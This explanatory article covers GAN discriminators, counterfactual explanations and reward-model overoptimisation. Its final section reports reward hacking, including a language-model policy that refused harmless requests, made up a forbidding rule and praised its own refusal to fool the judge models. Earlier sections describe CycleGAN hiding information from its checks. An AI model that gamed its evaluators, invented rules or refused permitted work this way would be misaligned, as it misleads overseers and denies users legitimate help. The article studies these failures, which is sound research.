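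Schwarz, Liao and Geiger (2021), in *On the Frequency Bias of Generative Models*, tested the discriminator separately by removing the generator and letting the discriminator's gradients adjust the pixels of ten images directly. When low and high frequencies were equally strong in the target images, the gradients corrected both at about the same pace. Weak frequencies stayed wrong wherever they were in the spectrum. High frequencies are weak in natural photographs, which makes discriminators look insensitive to fine detail in general.

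The researchers then examined StyleGAN2, a leading generator at the time. A classifier given only the spectrum could tell StyleGAN2's images from real ones 92% of the time for both cats and dogs and 99% for human faces, where guessing would give 50%. Further training with a second discriminator, also given only the spectrum, cut these figures to 80% for cats, 66% for dogs and 94% for faces. But it also worsened the standard measure of image quality, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares features that a trained image classifier extracts from real and generated pictures. Lower is better, and FID rose for all three categories, from 7.4 to 12.1 for dogs.

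*Exploring The Effect of High-frequency Components in GANs Training* (2021) concludes nearly the opposite, that discriminators rely too much on high frequencies as a shortcut and so neglect the broader picture. Schwarz and colleagues' experiment is the cleaner test of what a discriminator's gradients can correct, because it has no generator that could confuse the result. On either account, a very simple second checker could catch errors that remained after millions of comparisons by the discriminator.

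### CycleGAN's hidden signal

In CycleGAN, a system for translating between two kinds of image, the generator's errors get past two checks at once. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 street maps. One network, F, turns photographs into maps, and another, G, turns maps into photographs. A discriminator for each kind of image checks that the outputs look real. The second check, cycle consistency, penalises any difference between a photograph and G's reconstruction of it from F's map. This is meant to make the map represent the actual place.

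A map holds much less information than a photograph, so translating a photograph into a map and back should lose details such as the colour of a roof. Chu and colleagues found that G, the model that turns maps into photographs, restored these details almost perfectly. In one case it reproduced a pattern of black dots on a white roof, although the map showed plain grey there. F, the model that made the map, had encoded the details as tiny variations in the map's pixels.

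To test this, they added noise to the maps before passing them to G. Noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256, which people cannot see, disrupted the reconstruction almost as much as noise of any strength could. Ordinary JPEG compression destroyed the reconstruction. Smoother noise, which alters the broader shapes that people read as the map, had little effect. Most of the information G used was therefore in the faint signal.

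The discriminator accepted the maps because they looked like maps, and the cycle check passed because the photographs came back intact. The cycle check was especially weak because training rewarded G as well as F for reconstructing the photographs. Chu and colleagues found that, as training went on, they could make G produce a chosen photograph with smaller changes to a map. G had become more sensitive to hidden signals, which made it easier for F to encode the photographs in the maps.

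### GAN training since 2025

Mode collapse is now much easier to prevent than these early results suggest. In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) attribute much of it to the classic objective treating real and generated images separately. If one boundary divides all real images from generated ones, the generator can improve its score by moving its images just across that boundary, without covering the variety of real images beyond it. Their system, R3GAN, uses an older alternative called a relativistic loss, which keeps a boundary near every real image by scoring each generated image relative to a real one. They also added penalties to stop the discriminator's score from changing too steeply around real or generated images.

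The R3GAN paper tests its objective on a set of images with 1,000 equally common combinations of handwritten digits. With both penalties, a small generator produced 693 of the combinations under the classic loss and all 1,000 under the relativistic loss. Without the penalty on generated images, training broke down under either loss. On photographs, R3GAN covered more of the real variety than earlier GANs, and about as much as, or slightly less than, diffusion models, which make an image by removing noise in many steps.

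Huang and colleagues also describe an error that the discriminator can share with FID, the quality measure. Some GANs build their discriminator on a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and FID uses a classifier trained on the same set. These GANs get better FID scores, but earlier studies found that people do not rate their images any higher. One such GAN, StyleGAN-XL, has a better FID score than R3GAN on CIFAR-10 (1.85 against 1.96, where lower is better), although its images cover less of the variety in the real data.

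GANs also improve with size when designers adjust the training to suit. *Scalable GANs with Transformers* (Hyun, Lee and Heo, 2025) reports an FID of 2.18 (lower is better) on ImageNet pictures with a one-step generator. The best comparable one-step diffusion-type model scored 3.43 after four times as many passes through the data. Diffusion models that take hundreds of steps still do better, with scores as low as 1.35.

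Much of the current use of discriminators is in making diffusion models faster. Developers train a student model to produce in one or a few steps what the original produces in dozens, and a discriminator helps keep the student's images sharp. According to *High-Fidelity Two-Step Image Generation via Teacher-Aligned End-to-End Distillation* (2026), a common design builds the discriminator on a frozen copy of a diffusion model, so the student and discriminator may derive from the same model. In *AdvDMD*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) also use the discriminator's score as a reward for reinforcement learning. Their four-step version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 outperformed the 40-step original on a test of following detailed prompts.

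In *ROAD*, Li, You and Huang (2026) trained one-step generators with only a discriminator and got better FID scores than the slower originals. But they first had to deal with a blind spot that developed during training. Their discriminator takes features from a frozen image-recognition network after they have been randomly mixed. Designers normally choose the random mixing at the start and keep it fixed. With fixed mixing, image quality improved quickly, then fluctuated and slowly declined, while the discriminator still separated real from generated images by a wide margin.

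When Li and colleagues replaced the mixing with a new random one, that margin fell from about 5.0 to about 0. This alone could mean only that the discriminator's parameters worked just with the mixing they had trained on. The researchers got stronger evidence by training new, simple classifiers on each version of the features. These classifiers were worse at telling real images from generated ones through the original mixing than through a fresh one. The generator had removed the differences that the discriminator could easily measure and left more of the others. Redrawing the mixing every 5,000 training steps, while keeping everything both networks had learned, prevented the late decline.

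## Does a discriminator make counterfactuals trustworthy?

A discriminator can also check proposed changes to real data. When a bank's classifier refuses a loan, the applicant may want to know the smallest change to the application that would have reversed the decision. An answer such as "with $4,000 more income, you would have got the loan" is a counterfactual explanation. Anyone with access to the classifier can confirm this by running it on the altered application. It is much harder to tell whether the altered application describes a person who could exist, and some systems train a discriminator to judge this.

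### Searching for the smallest change

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, set out the standard search. Let x be the original application, x′ an altered one, f(x′) the classifier's score for it and y′ the score needed. The search looks for the x′ that minimises:

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises missing the target score, and the second penalises distance from the original. The procedure adjusts the application while keeping the classifier's parameters fixed. It raises the weight λ and repeats until the score is close enough to the target.

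Wachter and colleagues suggest calculating the distance by dividing the change in each feature by how much that feature typically varies, then adding up the results. Suppose income typically varies by $8,000 and debt by $2,000. Earning $4,000 more is then a distance of 0.5, and paying off $2,000 of debt is a distance of 1. If either change would get the loan approved, the search returns the extra income.

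The formula doesn't require x′ to make sense. In one test, a small network predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. The search looked for changes that would give each student an average prediction. When the distance ignored how much each feature varies, the search set race, coded as 0 or 1 in the data, to values such as 0.3 and −1.0. When the researchers restricted race to 0 or 1, the search produced grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4 for students whose real averages were 3.7 and 2.7. Using a distance that accounted for how much each feature varies removed the absurd grades.

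Images are harder to fix this way, because tiny changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in the score. Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, ran the basic search on a digit classifier that was more than 90% accurate. When the search was used to turn a nine into a seven, it returned an image that still looked like the original nine, though the classifier was confident it was a seven. Attackers use the same kind of search to fool classifiers. Training shapes a classifier's scores mainly around real examples, and the search uses whatever scores it finds elsewhere.

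### How CounteRGAN uses a discriminator

*CounteRGAN* (Nemirovsky, Thiebaut and colleagues, 2021) replaced the search with a generator and added a discriminator to keep the generator's proposals realistic. The generator outputs only the changes, called a residual, and the system adds them to the original record. A generator that outputs a whole new record can ignore the original. When the researchers used an ordinary GAN to turn various digits into fours, it produced nearly the same four every time, a failure called mode collapse.

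CounteRGAN adds two terms to the usual GAN objective for a discriminator D and a generator G:

V = average of log D(x) + average of log(1 − D(x + G(x))) + average of log(1 − C(x + G(x))) + penalty on the size of G(x)

Here C is the probability that the classifier being explained assigns to the desired decision. The first two terms alone would train the generator to change nothing, since the original records are already real. The third term rewards changing the decision, and the penalty favours small changes to few features.

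A second version works without the classifier's gradients. It drops the third term and weights each real record by the classifier's score for it. With ideal networks, the altered records would match the real data reweighted by those scores, so they would also reflect any scores the classifier gives for bad reasons.

The researchers compared the first version with an ordinary GAN, with Wachter and colleagues' gradient search, and with a prototype search that pulls records towards typical examples of the wanted class. They used images of handwritten digits, data on diabetes patients, and COMPAS, a set of arrest records from Florida used to predict reoffending. Lower scores are better for realism error and size of change.

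| Data | Measure | Gradient search | Prototype search | Ordinary GAN | CounteRGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Gain in probability of the wanted class | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Digits | Realism error (real test data: 3.89) | 4.56 | 4.58 | 4.50 | 3.95 |
| Digits | Size of change | 20.6 | 54.2 | 152.0 | 79.5 |
| Diabetes | Gain in probability | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Diabetes | Realism error (real test data: 1.84) | 2.20 | 2.03 | 3.33 | 1.79 |
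| Diabetes | Size of change | 1.64 | 1.14 | 9.46 | 6.91 |
| COMPAS | Gain in probability | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| COMPAS | Realism error (real test data: 0.87) | 1.60 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| COMPAS | Size of change | 2.07 | 0.53 | 7.32 | 0.85 |

CounteRGAN's clearest advantage is speed. Once trained, it took 13 milliseconds per digit, against more than four seconds for either search. It did well on the digits and the diabetes data, but on COMPAS it raised the probability of the wanted decision by only 0.07, compared with 0.38 for gradient search. However, some of gradient search's success came from impossible records, including one that removed nine prior offences from a man who had three.

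The realism error comes from another learned model, an autoencoder, which compresses a record and then reconstructs it. Several methods had lower errors than real test data, so a very low error probably means that a record is typical, and is little evidence that it is real. The ordinary GAN had the lowest error on COMPAS while making by far the largest changes. The autoencoder also learned from the same training data as the discriminator, so it may miss the same faults. *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) still measures plausibility this way.

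### Realistic records that nobody can reach

CounteRGAN's counterfactual for the man with three prior offences made him six years older and removed two of the offences, which raised the classifier's estimated probability that he would not reoffend from 0.36 to 0.71. A 30-year-old with one prior offence is realistic, but nobody can erase past offences. The discriminator receives only the altered record, so it cannot assess whether the original could change into it.

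Designers can rule out some changes by hand. In the diabetes test, Nemirovsky and colleagues cancelled any change to a patient's age, number of pregnancies or family history. But they did so after generating the changes, so the final record was not the one the generator had learned to make realistic. A list of fixed features also doesn't capture how the other features affect each other. If a loan applicant moves to a better-paid job, for example, their time with the current employer goes back to zero.

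Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out cause and effect because accurate causal models are hard to build and to explain to the public. The resulting explanations can still help someone spot an error in their data or challenge a decision, but they are less reliable as advice on what to do next.

A discriminator can also make evidence of bias harder to interpret. The search in the law school test had no realism term, so it would change a student's race only if the prediction depended on it. It changed the race of both black students shown, which revealed the network's bias. The second version of CounteRGAN changed the race of the man in the COMPAS example from black to white, and Nemirovsky and colleagues took this as a sign that the classifier was probably biased. They may be right, but this generator also learned to match the mix of records that the classifier scores well. If more of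 those records belong to white defendants for some other reason, such as fewer recorded offences, the generator could change race even if the classifier didn't use it. Changing only the man's race and rerunning the classifier would be a better test.

### GANITE and the treatment a patient did not get

Medical records show what happened after the treatment a patient received, but not what would have happened after another. Yoon, Jordan and van der Schaar (2018), in *GANITE*, used a GAN to fill in the missing outcomes. For a choice between two treatments, it works as follows:

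1. A generator receives a patient's features, the treatment given and its outcome, and produces an outcome for the other treatment.
2. A discriminator sees the features and both outcomes, and guesses which one came from the record.
3. The two networks train against each other until the discriminator can no longer tell from the outcomes.
4. A second generator trains on the completed records to predict both outcomes from the features alone, so that it can be used for new patients.

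The discriminator does provide a check on the generated outcomes. If too many of them were recoveries, for instance, it could use that excess to tell them from real ones. The generated outcomes for one group of patients therefore have to resemble the real outcomes of similar patients who had the other treatment.

This still doesn't establish what would have happened to any particular patient. Suppose 100 patients take a drug and 50 recover, while 100 similar patients go without it and 50 recover. The drug might do nothing, or it might cure everyone who would have stayed ill and harm everyone who would have recovered. One generator could copy each patient's real outcome as the counterfactual, and another could reverse it. Either would produce the same mix of outcome pairs in both groups, so even a perfect discriminator could only guess which outcome in each pair was real. Both generators imply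 that the drug has no effect on average, which may be all a doctor needs, but they give opposite counterfactuals for every patient.

Even the estimated average effect can be wrong. GAN methods of this kind assume strong ignorability, which includes the condition that treatment choice is unrelated to how patients would fare, among those with the same recorded features. If doctors give the drug to frailer patients and the records don't mention frailty, the generator will fill in the frail patients' missing outcomes using those of healthier people. The discriminator has only the same records, so it cannot detect the mistake. *Individualized treatment effect estimation with compromised adversarial nets*, which describes a later GAN method, acknowledges that this assumption is often hard to validate and that nobody can observe the true effect on an individual. A randomised trial would remove the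 bias in the average but still show only one outcome per patient.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation of a classifier should also reflect what the classifier has learned. Altmeyer and colleagues call a counterfactual plausible if it could have come from the same distribution as real examples of the target class, and faithful if it could have come from the distribution the classifier has learned for that class. If the classifier has learned that distribution poorly, a faithful counterfactual will look odd, which gives the user reason to doubt the classifier.

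They argue that a separate generative model can hide this warning. They tested REVISE, a method that searches only among records that a variational autoencoder, a type of generative model, can produce. When REVISE turned the nine into a seven, the result looked much more like a real seven than the basic search's did. But much of that realism came from the autoencoder, so the result was weak evidence that the classifier had learned what a seven looks like.

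Their own method, ECCCo, uses no second model. It adds two penalties to the basic search, one favouring inputs with a high raw score from the classifier for the target class and the other discouraging inputs whose classification is uncertain. To measure faithfulness, the researchers started from random inputs and repeatedly adjusted them, with some noise, towards a higher raw score. The resulting samples approximate the inputs the classifier associates with the class, and a counterfactual is more faithful the closer it is to them.

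They compared the methods on California housing data, using a group of ordinary neural networks and a group also trained to model the data itself.

| Classifier | Method | Average distance from real examples | Average distance from the classifier's samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | REVISE | 0.58 | 3.96 |
| Ordinary | ECCCo | 1.94 | 3.69 |
| Also trained to model the data | REVISE | 0.59 | 1.39 |
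| Also trained to model the data | ECCCo | 0.69 | 1.40 |

REVISE's explanations looked about equally realistic for both classifiers, so a user could not have told from them which classifier had learned the data better. ECCCo's explanations were far less realistic for the ordinary classifier than for the better one, so they showed the difference. For the better classifier, the two methods were about equally faithful, so using a generative model, as REVISE does, does not always make explanations less faithful.

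The faithfulness measure favours ECCCo, because ECCCo optimises for the same high raw scores that define the classifier's samples. The differences in faithfulness were also tiny on handwritten digits. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) provides a more practical test by using counterfactuals to train classifiers. ECCCo's counterfactuals were the most useful of the three kinds tried, which included REVISE's. Neither study tested a GAN's discriminator, but the argument should apply to one, since a discriminator also scores realism without regard to what the classifier has learned.

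### Where a discriminator helps

A discriminator can keep a generator away from many adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a classifier. Zhao (2020), in *Fast Real-time Counterfactual Explanations*, trained a similar residual generator on digits, letters and Chinese characters and reported that it produced none. Zhao suggests that the discriminator made fooling the classifier harder, but gives no count of adversarial examples and did not test the system without the discriminator. The method did less well on bird species. Del Ser, Barredo-Arrieta and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Trade-off between Plausibility, Change Intensity and Adversarial Power*, used a GAN to offer users a range of counterfactuals that balance realism, size of change and effect on the classifier. They report that these helped reveal bias and gaps in the data.

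How much a discriminator helps depends on where the classifier goes wrong. In *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training example of the same class and the classifier predicts that class along the whole path. Otherwise, the counterfactual lies in an isolated region that contains no such example. In five tests on small datasets, between 29% and 81% of the cases examined had at least one such region nearby.

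Some of the regions a classifier gets wrong are far from any real data, and a discriminator should reject records there as unrealistic. Others are surrounded by real examples of the opposite class. For example, a refused applicant's altered application might fall in a small region that the classifier approves by mistake, even though all similar applicants were refused. The application would look normal, so a discriminator that checks only for realism would accept it.

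These pockets do not invalidate most explanations. Laugel and colleagues tried three search methods, none with a discriminator, on cases where pockets made up more than a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals. Between 63% and 100% of the results were justified, depending on the method and dataset. *Neural Networks Decoded* (Diallo, Belle and Patras, 2024) combines a discriminator with a requirement that counterfactuals stay close to real examples of the target class, which should help them avoid both kinds of pocket.

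*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) treats realism as only one of three conditions for a faithful counterfactual. The class must also stay the same under small further changes, and the change must follow the direction in which the classifier separates the two classes. Since nobody can check these conditions directly for images, the paper instead tests whether the change also alters a second classifier's prediction. A change that works on only one classifier probably exploits a quirk of that classifier. But a faithful explanation of a classifier that relies on such a quirk would fail this test, and a meaningless change could pass it if both classifiers have the same weakness.

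## What happens when a policy is trained against a fixed reward model or judge?

The quality of the policy's outputs usually improves at first, then stalls or falls while the checker's score keeps rising. Researchers call this later phase overoptimisation or reward hacking, because the extra reward now comes from the checker's errors. Most of the evidence comes from language models, where the checker is either a reward model that predicts human preferences or another language model acting as a judge. A GAN's discriminator keeps training alongside the generator, but many developers freeze the reward model before they train the policy, so the policy can exploit any mistake in the reward model for the whole run.

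### From human preferences to a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has four steps:

1. Developers train a language model on example answers written by people. This gives the initial policy.
2. The initial policy writes several answers to each of many prompts, and people pick the better answer in each pair.
3. A reward model learns to predict those choices. It is usually a language model altered to output a single number, the reward.
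4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to earn a higher reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the initial policy.

The third step needs a way to turn choices into scores. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted chance that a person prefers A is:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

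The training loss for each pair is −log of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the model predicts a 73% chance that a person prefers A. The loss is then 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. When they chose B, training pushes B's score up relative to A's, eventually past it.

The formula uses only the difference between scores, so a reward of 2 means nothing on its own. If both answers are wrong, the person still picks one, and the reward model learns only that the chosen answer is better than the other.

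### The initial policy as a second constraint

The penalty in the fourth step uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a new policy P and an initial policy Q, it is:

KL(P ‖ Q) = sum over all outputs x of P(x) · log(P(x) / Q(x))

If the initial policy gives a blunt reply half the time and a polite one half the time, and training raises the polite share to 90%, the KL divergence is 0.37. If the blunt reply disappears, it is 0.69. It becomes infinite if the new policy writes something the initial policy never would. The full training objective is then:

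average reward − λ · KL(policy ‖ initial policy)

The weight λ sets how much extra reward justifies a given departure from the initial policy. The best policy for this objective multiplies each output's original probability by e^(reward/λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the initial policy writes a particular nonsensical answer once in a million attempts and λ is 0.1, the reward model would have to score that answer about 1.4 points above ordinary answers for it to make up more than half of the best policy's output. The penalty therefore suppresses rare outputs that the reward model overrates, but only if it overrates them by a small enough margin.

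RLHF with a KL penalty constrains the policy with two learned models, the reward model and the initial policy, and they can share errors. A popular misconception appears often in the text the initial policy was trained on, so repeating it adds almost nothing to the KL penalty. If the people whose comparisons trained the reward model also believed the misconception, the reward model will score it highly too.

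### Measuring the rise and fall

Later work builds on the measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Tracking real quality throughout training would take a huge number of human judgements, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This gold model compared pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its choices. They then trained a policy against each smaller model, called the proxy, and used the gold score only to measure how good the policy's answers were.

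They optimised against the proxy in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n, which samples n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. For best-of-n, a formula gives the KL divergence directly as log n − (n − 1)/n. With d standing for the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold score R:

- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

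Here α describes the initial rate of improvement, and β describes how strongly further optimisation works against it. The researchers fitted both numbers separately for each method. In reinforcement learning, a single value of α worked for reward models of every size, and only β changed. They chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve probably fails very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

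With α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n gives:

| Answers sampled per prompt | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| 22,000 | 9.0 | 3.0 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.0 | 0 |

Most of the gain in the gold score comes from the first ten samples. The score peaks at about 150 samples, and by 22,000 it has lost a quarter of that gain. The proxy score rises throughout the table, so a developer who watched only that score would miss the decline.

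One prompt in the experiment was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, the proxy scored a sponge highest. Among 100, it scored a tornado highest, at almost four times the sponge's score, but the gold model scored the tornado below zero. Results for single prompts are erratic, though. Among 30,000 answers, the proxy's top choice was a pothole, which the gold model scored slightly higher than the sponge.

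### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

Random error in the proxy cannot explain the fall in the gold score. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with the same spread, then the gold score rises on average by half of any gain in the proxy score. Choosing answers with higher proxy scores would therefore always give better answers on average.

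Quality falls only if the reward model's errors get worse as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues think this happens mainly because optimisation pushes answers outside the range of the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the answers and to overoptimise them, so the same KL divergence does not mean the same search pressure under different methods. The two methods looked much more alike at equal proxy scores, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

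They also varied the KL penalty. A larger penalty made training settle at a smaller KL divergence but did not improve the gold score at any given divergence, so it had much the same effect as stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

### What larger reward models and more data change

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked higher and at a larger d. Under the best-of-n formula, halving β from 0.25 to 0.125 doubles the peak gold score from 1 to 2, but it also moves the peak to d = 4, which takes 24 million samples per prompt to reach. A better checker can therefore help much more when the method can search further.

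A larger policy gained less from the same reward model because it started out better. Its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence as the smaller policy's, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about the same. Gao and colleagues tried only two policy sizes, so this is weak evidence that stronger policies don't exploit a checker more than weaker ones do.

More comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. Training on four times as many different comparisons helped substantially, while repeating the same comparisons four times made no difference.

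Gao and colleagues did not find a simple rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K the allowed KL divergence, the achievable gain in real quality grows roughly as:

√(the smaller of log M and K)

In the theoretical model, the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a bell curve. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and provide no information about any others, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those 2M. The expected maximum of N draws from a bell curve grows only as the square root of log N. The same square root applies to K, because a small KL divergence allows only limited selection.

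In practice, the KL limit should grow with log M, where M is the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons raise the limit by only about 2.3 units. The policy risks overoptimisation if the limit is looser than this, and doesn't make full use of what the reward model has learned if it is tighter.

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. Plain log M explained 99.0%, so the results support strongly diminishing returns more clearly than they support the exact formula. If quality were exactly proportional to √(log M), increasing the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by about 40%. The experiments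 selected or reweighted answers from a fixed pool and did not train a policy.

### When a KL penalty can fail completely

The KL penalty relies on a policy having to change a lot to exploit the reward model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that this assumption can fail if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error larger than t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Very large errors are still rare in this case, but a policy can exploit them while changing only a little.

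Consider two reward models. Under the initial policy, the first overstates an answer's quality by more than t with probability 1/t³, which is heavy-tailed. The second does so with probability e^−t, which is light-tailed. Now change the policy so that it gives these badly overrated answers with probability 1/t and otherwise behaves as before. The average reward rises by about 1 or more in every case, because a bonus of t arrives 1/t of the time. The KL divergence is very different:

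| Size of the error, t | Share of answers that exploit it | KL divergence, heavy-tailed errors | KL divergence, light-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 1.00 |

When errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, the policy can increase its reward with almost no KL penalty by exploiting ever larger and rarer errors. Nearly all its answers stay the same, so their real quality does not improve. Kwa and colleagues show that the reward can grow without limit in this way while the KL divergence from the original policy shrinks to zero, so a stronger penalty does not rule such policies out.

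If the errors are light-tailed and independent of real quality, the best policy's real quality can instead rise without limit as the penalty weakens.

The theorem shows that the bad policies exist, but training might not find them. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined also looked light-tailed. The researchers scored 30,000 random sequences of text fragments and 16,000 chatbot-written texts, and most of the scores fell roughly along a bell curve. They then used an attack algorithm to search for text with an unusually high reward. If a policy output the best text from this search 1% of the time, its average reward would rise by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of 13.35. A stronger search might still find worse errors.

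Gao and colleagues saw quality fall anyway, so heavy tails are probably not the usual cause. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors depend on quality, so the answers a reward model overrates most tend to be bad. Capping the reward removes the heavy-tail problem but distorts the goal where very large gains matter. It does not prevent ordinary reward hacking, which occurred in two 2026 experiments with bounded scores.

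### Weak and strong verifiers with the same rubric

Many developers now replace the single reward score with a rubric, a list of criteria written for each prompt. A language model, called the verifier, marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share of the criteria that the answer meets, from 0 to 1.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies on medical and science questions with two verifiers, a weak one (GPT-4o-mini) and a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three more capable models from different developers graded the same answers against the same rubrics. Every 25 training steps, the researchers counted the criteria that the verifier had just started to credit but all three panel members rejected.

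| Subject | Verifier | New credits that the whole panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science | Weak | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine | Strong | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science | Strong | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of the medical run with the weak verifier, about two-thirds of the apparent new progress was false. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise of about 25 points as the main 7-billion-parameter policy. They gave better answers overall but still exploited the verifier.

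The weak and strong verifiers appeared to differ less before training. On answers from the untrained policy, the weak verifier wrongly credited 10.3% of all medical criteria and the strong one 4.8%. In science, the figures were 19.8% and 5.5%. Over the training runs, the weak verifier gave about seven times as many false credits as the strong one. The test on the untrained policy's answers therefore understated how much more exploitable the weak verifier was.

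The panel also consists of learned models, so it may share errors with the verifiers, but its members agree with medical and science experts about as closely as experts have agreed with each other in similar tests. Results were similar on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark. The policy's score under the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained under the strong verifier kept nearly all its gain. The researchers ran each configuration only once, so some of the difference could be chance.

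Developers may be able to detect the turning point without a panel. Mahmoud and colleagues had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then calculated how much less probable those answers became without the rubric. In the runs with the weak verifier, this difference stopped shrinking midway through training, close to the step where the panel's scores peaked, while the verifier's score was still rising.

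A strong verifier cannot correct a bad rubric. After training with the strong verifier on medical questions, the panel of three models preferred the new policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it judged by the rubric. When the same panel judged overall quality without the rubric, it preferred the untrained policy's answers on 78.4% of prompts. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but longer, less relevant and less accurate.

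This probably happened because 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a warning, and only 8.6% rewarded avoiding errors and other faults. It is easier to write down what a good answer should contain than to list every way it could go wrong. HealthBench also mostly rewards including content, so a rising score there doesn't rule out this problem.

### A policy that misled the gold judge too

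Gao and colleagues' method detects reward hacking by comparing the proxy with the gold model, so it reveals only errors on which the two disagree. They warned that reward models might be strongly correlated. They also expected their curves to stop fitting if policies became capable enough to manipulate the checker, which they thought the models of 2022 could not do.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found both problems with a policy of only 8 billion parameters. They used gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge, which scored answers from 0 to 9, and trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores. Some of the smaller judges gave a score immediately, while others, trained on the gold judge's written reasoning, wrote out their reasoning first. The researchers then trained several policies against each kind of judge.

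The judges that scored immediately failed in the usual way. Policies trained against them eventually received almost the maximum score from them, while the gold judge's scores fell. Larger judges delayed the fall and raised the peak gold score, but neither the largest judge, with 14 billion parameters, nor a KL penalty prevented the fall.

With the reasoning judges, the gold scores kept rising, slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then rapidly. When the researchers read the answers, they found that one policy, trained from Llama-3.1-8B, had learned to get high scores by refusing harmless requests. Asked for a short essay on good habits, it claimed that a rule forbade such writing, made up the text of the rule, and added a note praising its own refusal. The gold judge accepted the invented rule and gave the refusal a high score. All 100 answers the researchers inspected used this strategy.

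The gold judge still missed the trick after its instructions were rewritten to describe it. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a different model from the same developer, when it judged the public benchmark Arena-Hard. GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's creative writing to a standard model's about 90% of the time, which put the policy above several much stronger models. On the benchmark's harder general prompts, the policy won only 39% of the time, but another policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, reached 86% through similar manipulation.

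How the judges were trained seems to matter. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without the gold judge's written reasoning, the policies learned to exploit those judges but got low scores from the gold judge. A judge trained to copy the gold judge's reasoning has probably copied some of its weaknesses too. A policy that finds one of these shared weaknesses can exploit both judges, so comparing their scores doesn't reveal the reward hacking.

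A judge's agreement with the gold judge on ordinary answers did not predict what happened when a policy was trained against it. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, a 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 87.8, and a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9. Gold scores fell during training against the larger judge and became very high with the smaller one, but neither judge produced a policy that people would want to use.

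### People as the final judge

Anyone who had asked for an essay would notice that the trained policy had refused to write it. People can catch failures this obvious, but a reward model learns from human choices, including mistaken ones. A policy that exploits the reward model's errors may therefore also learn to exploit the human errors that caused them.

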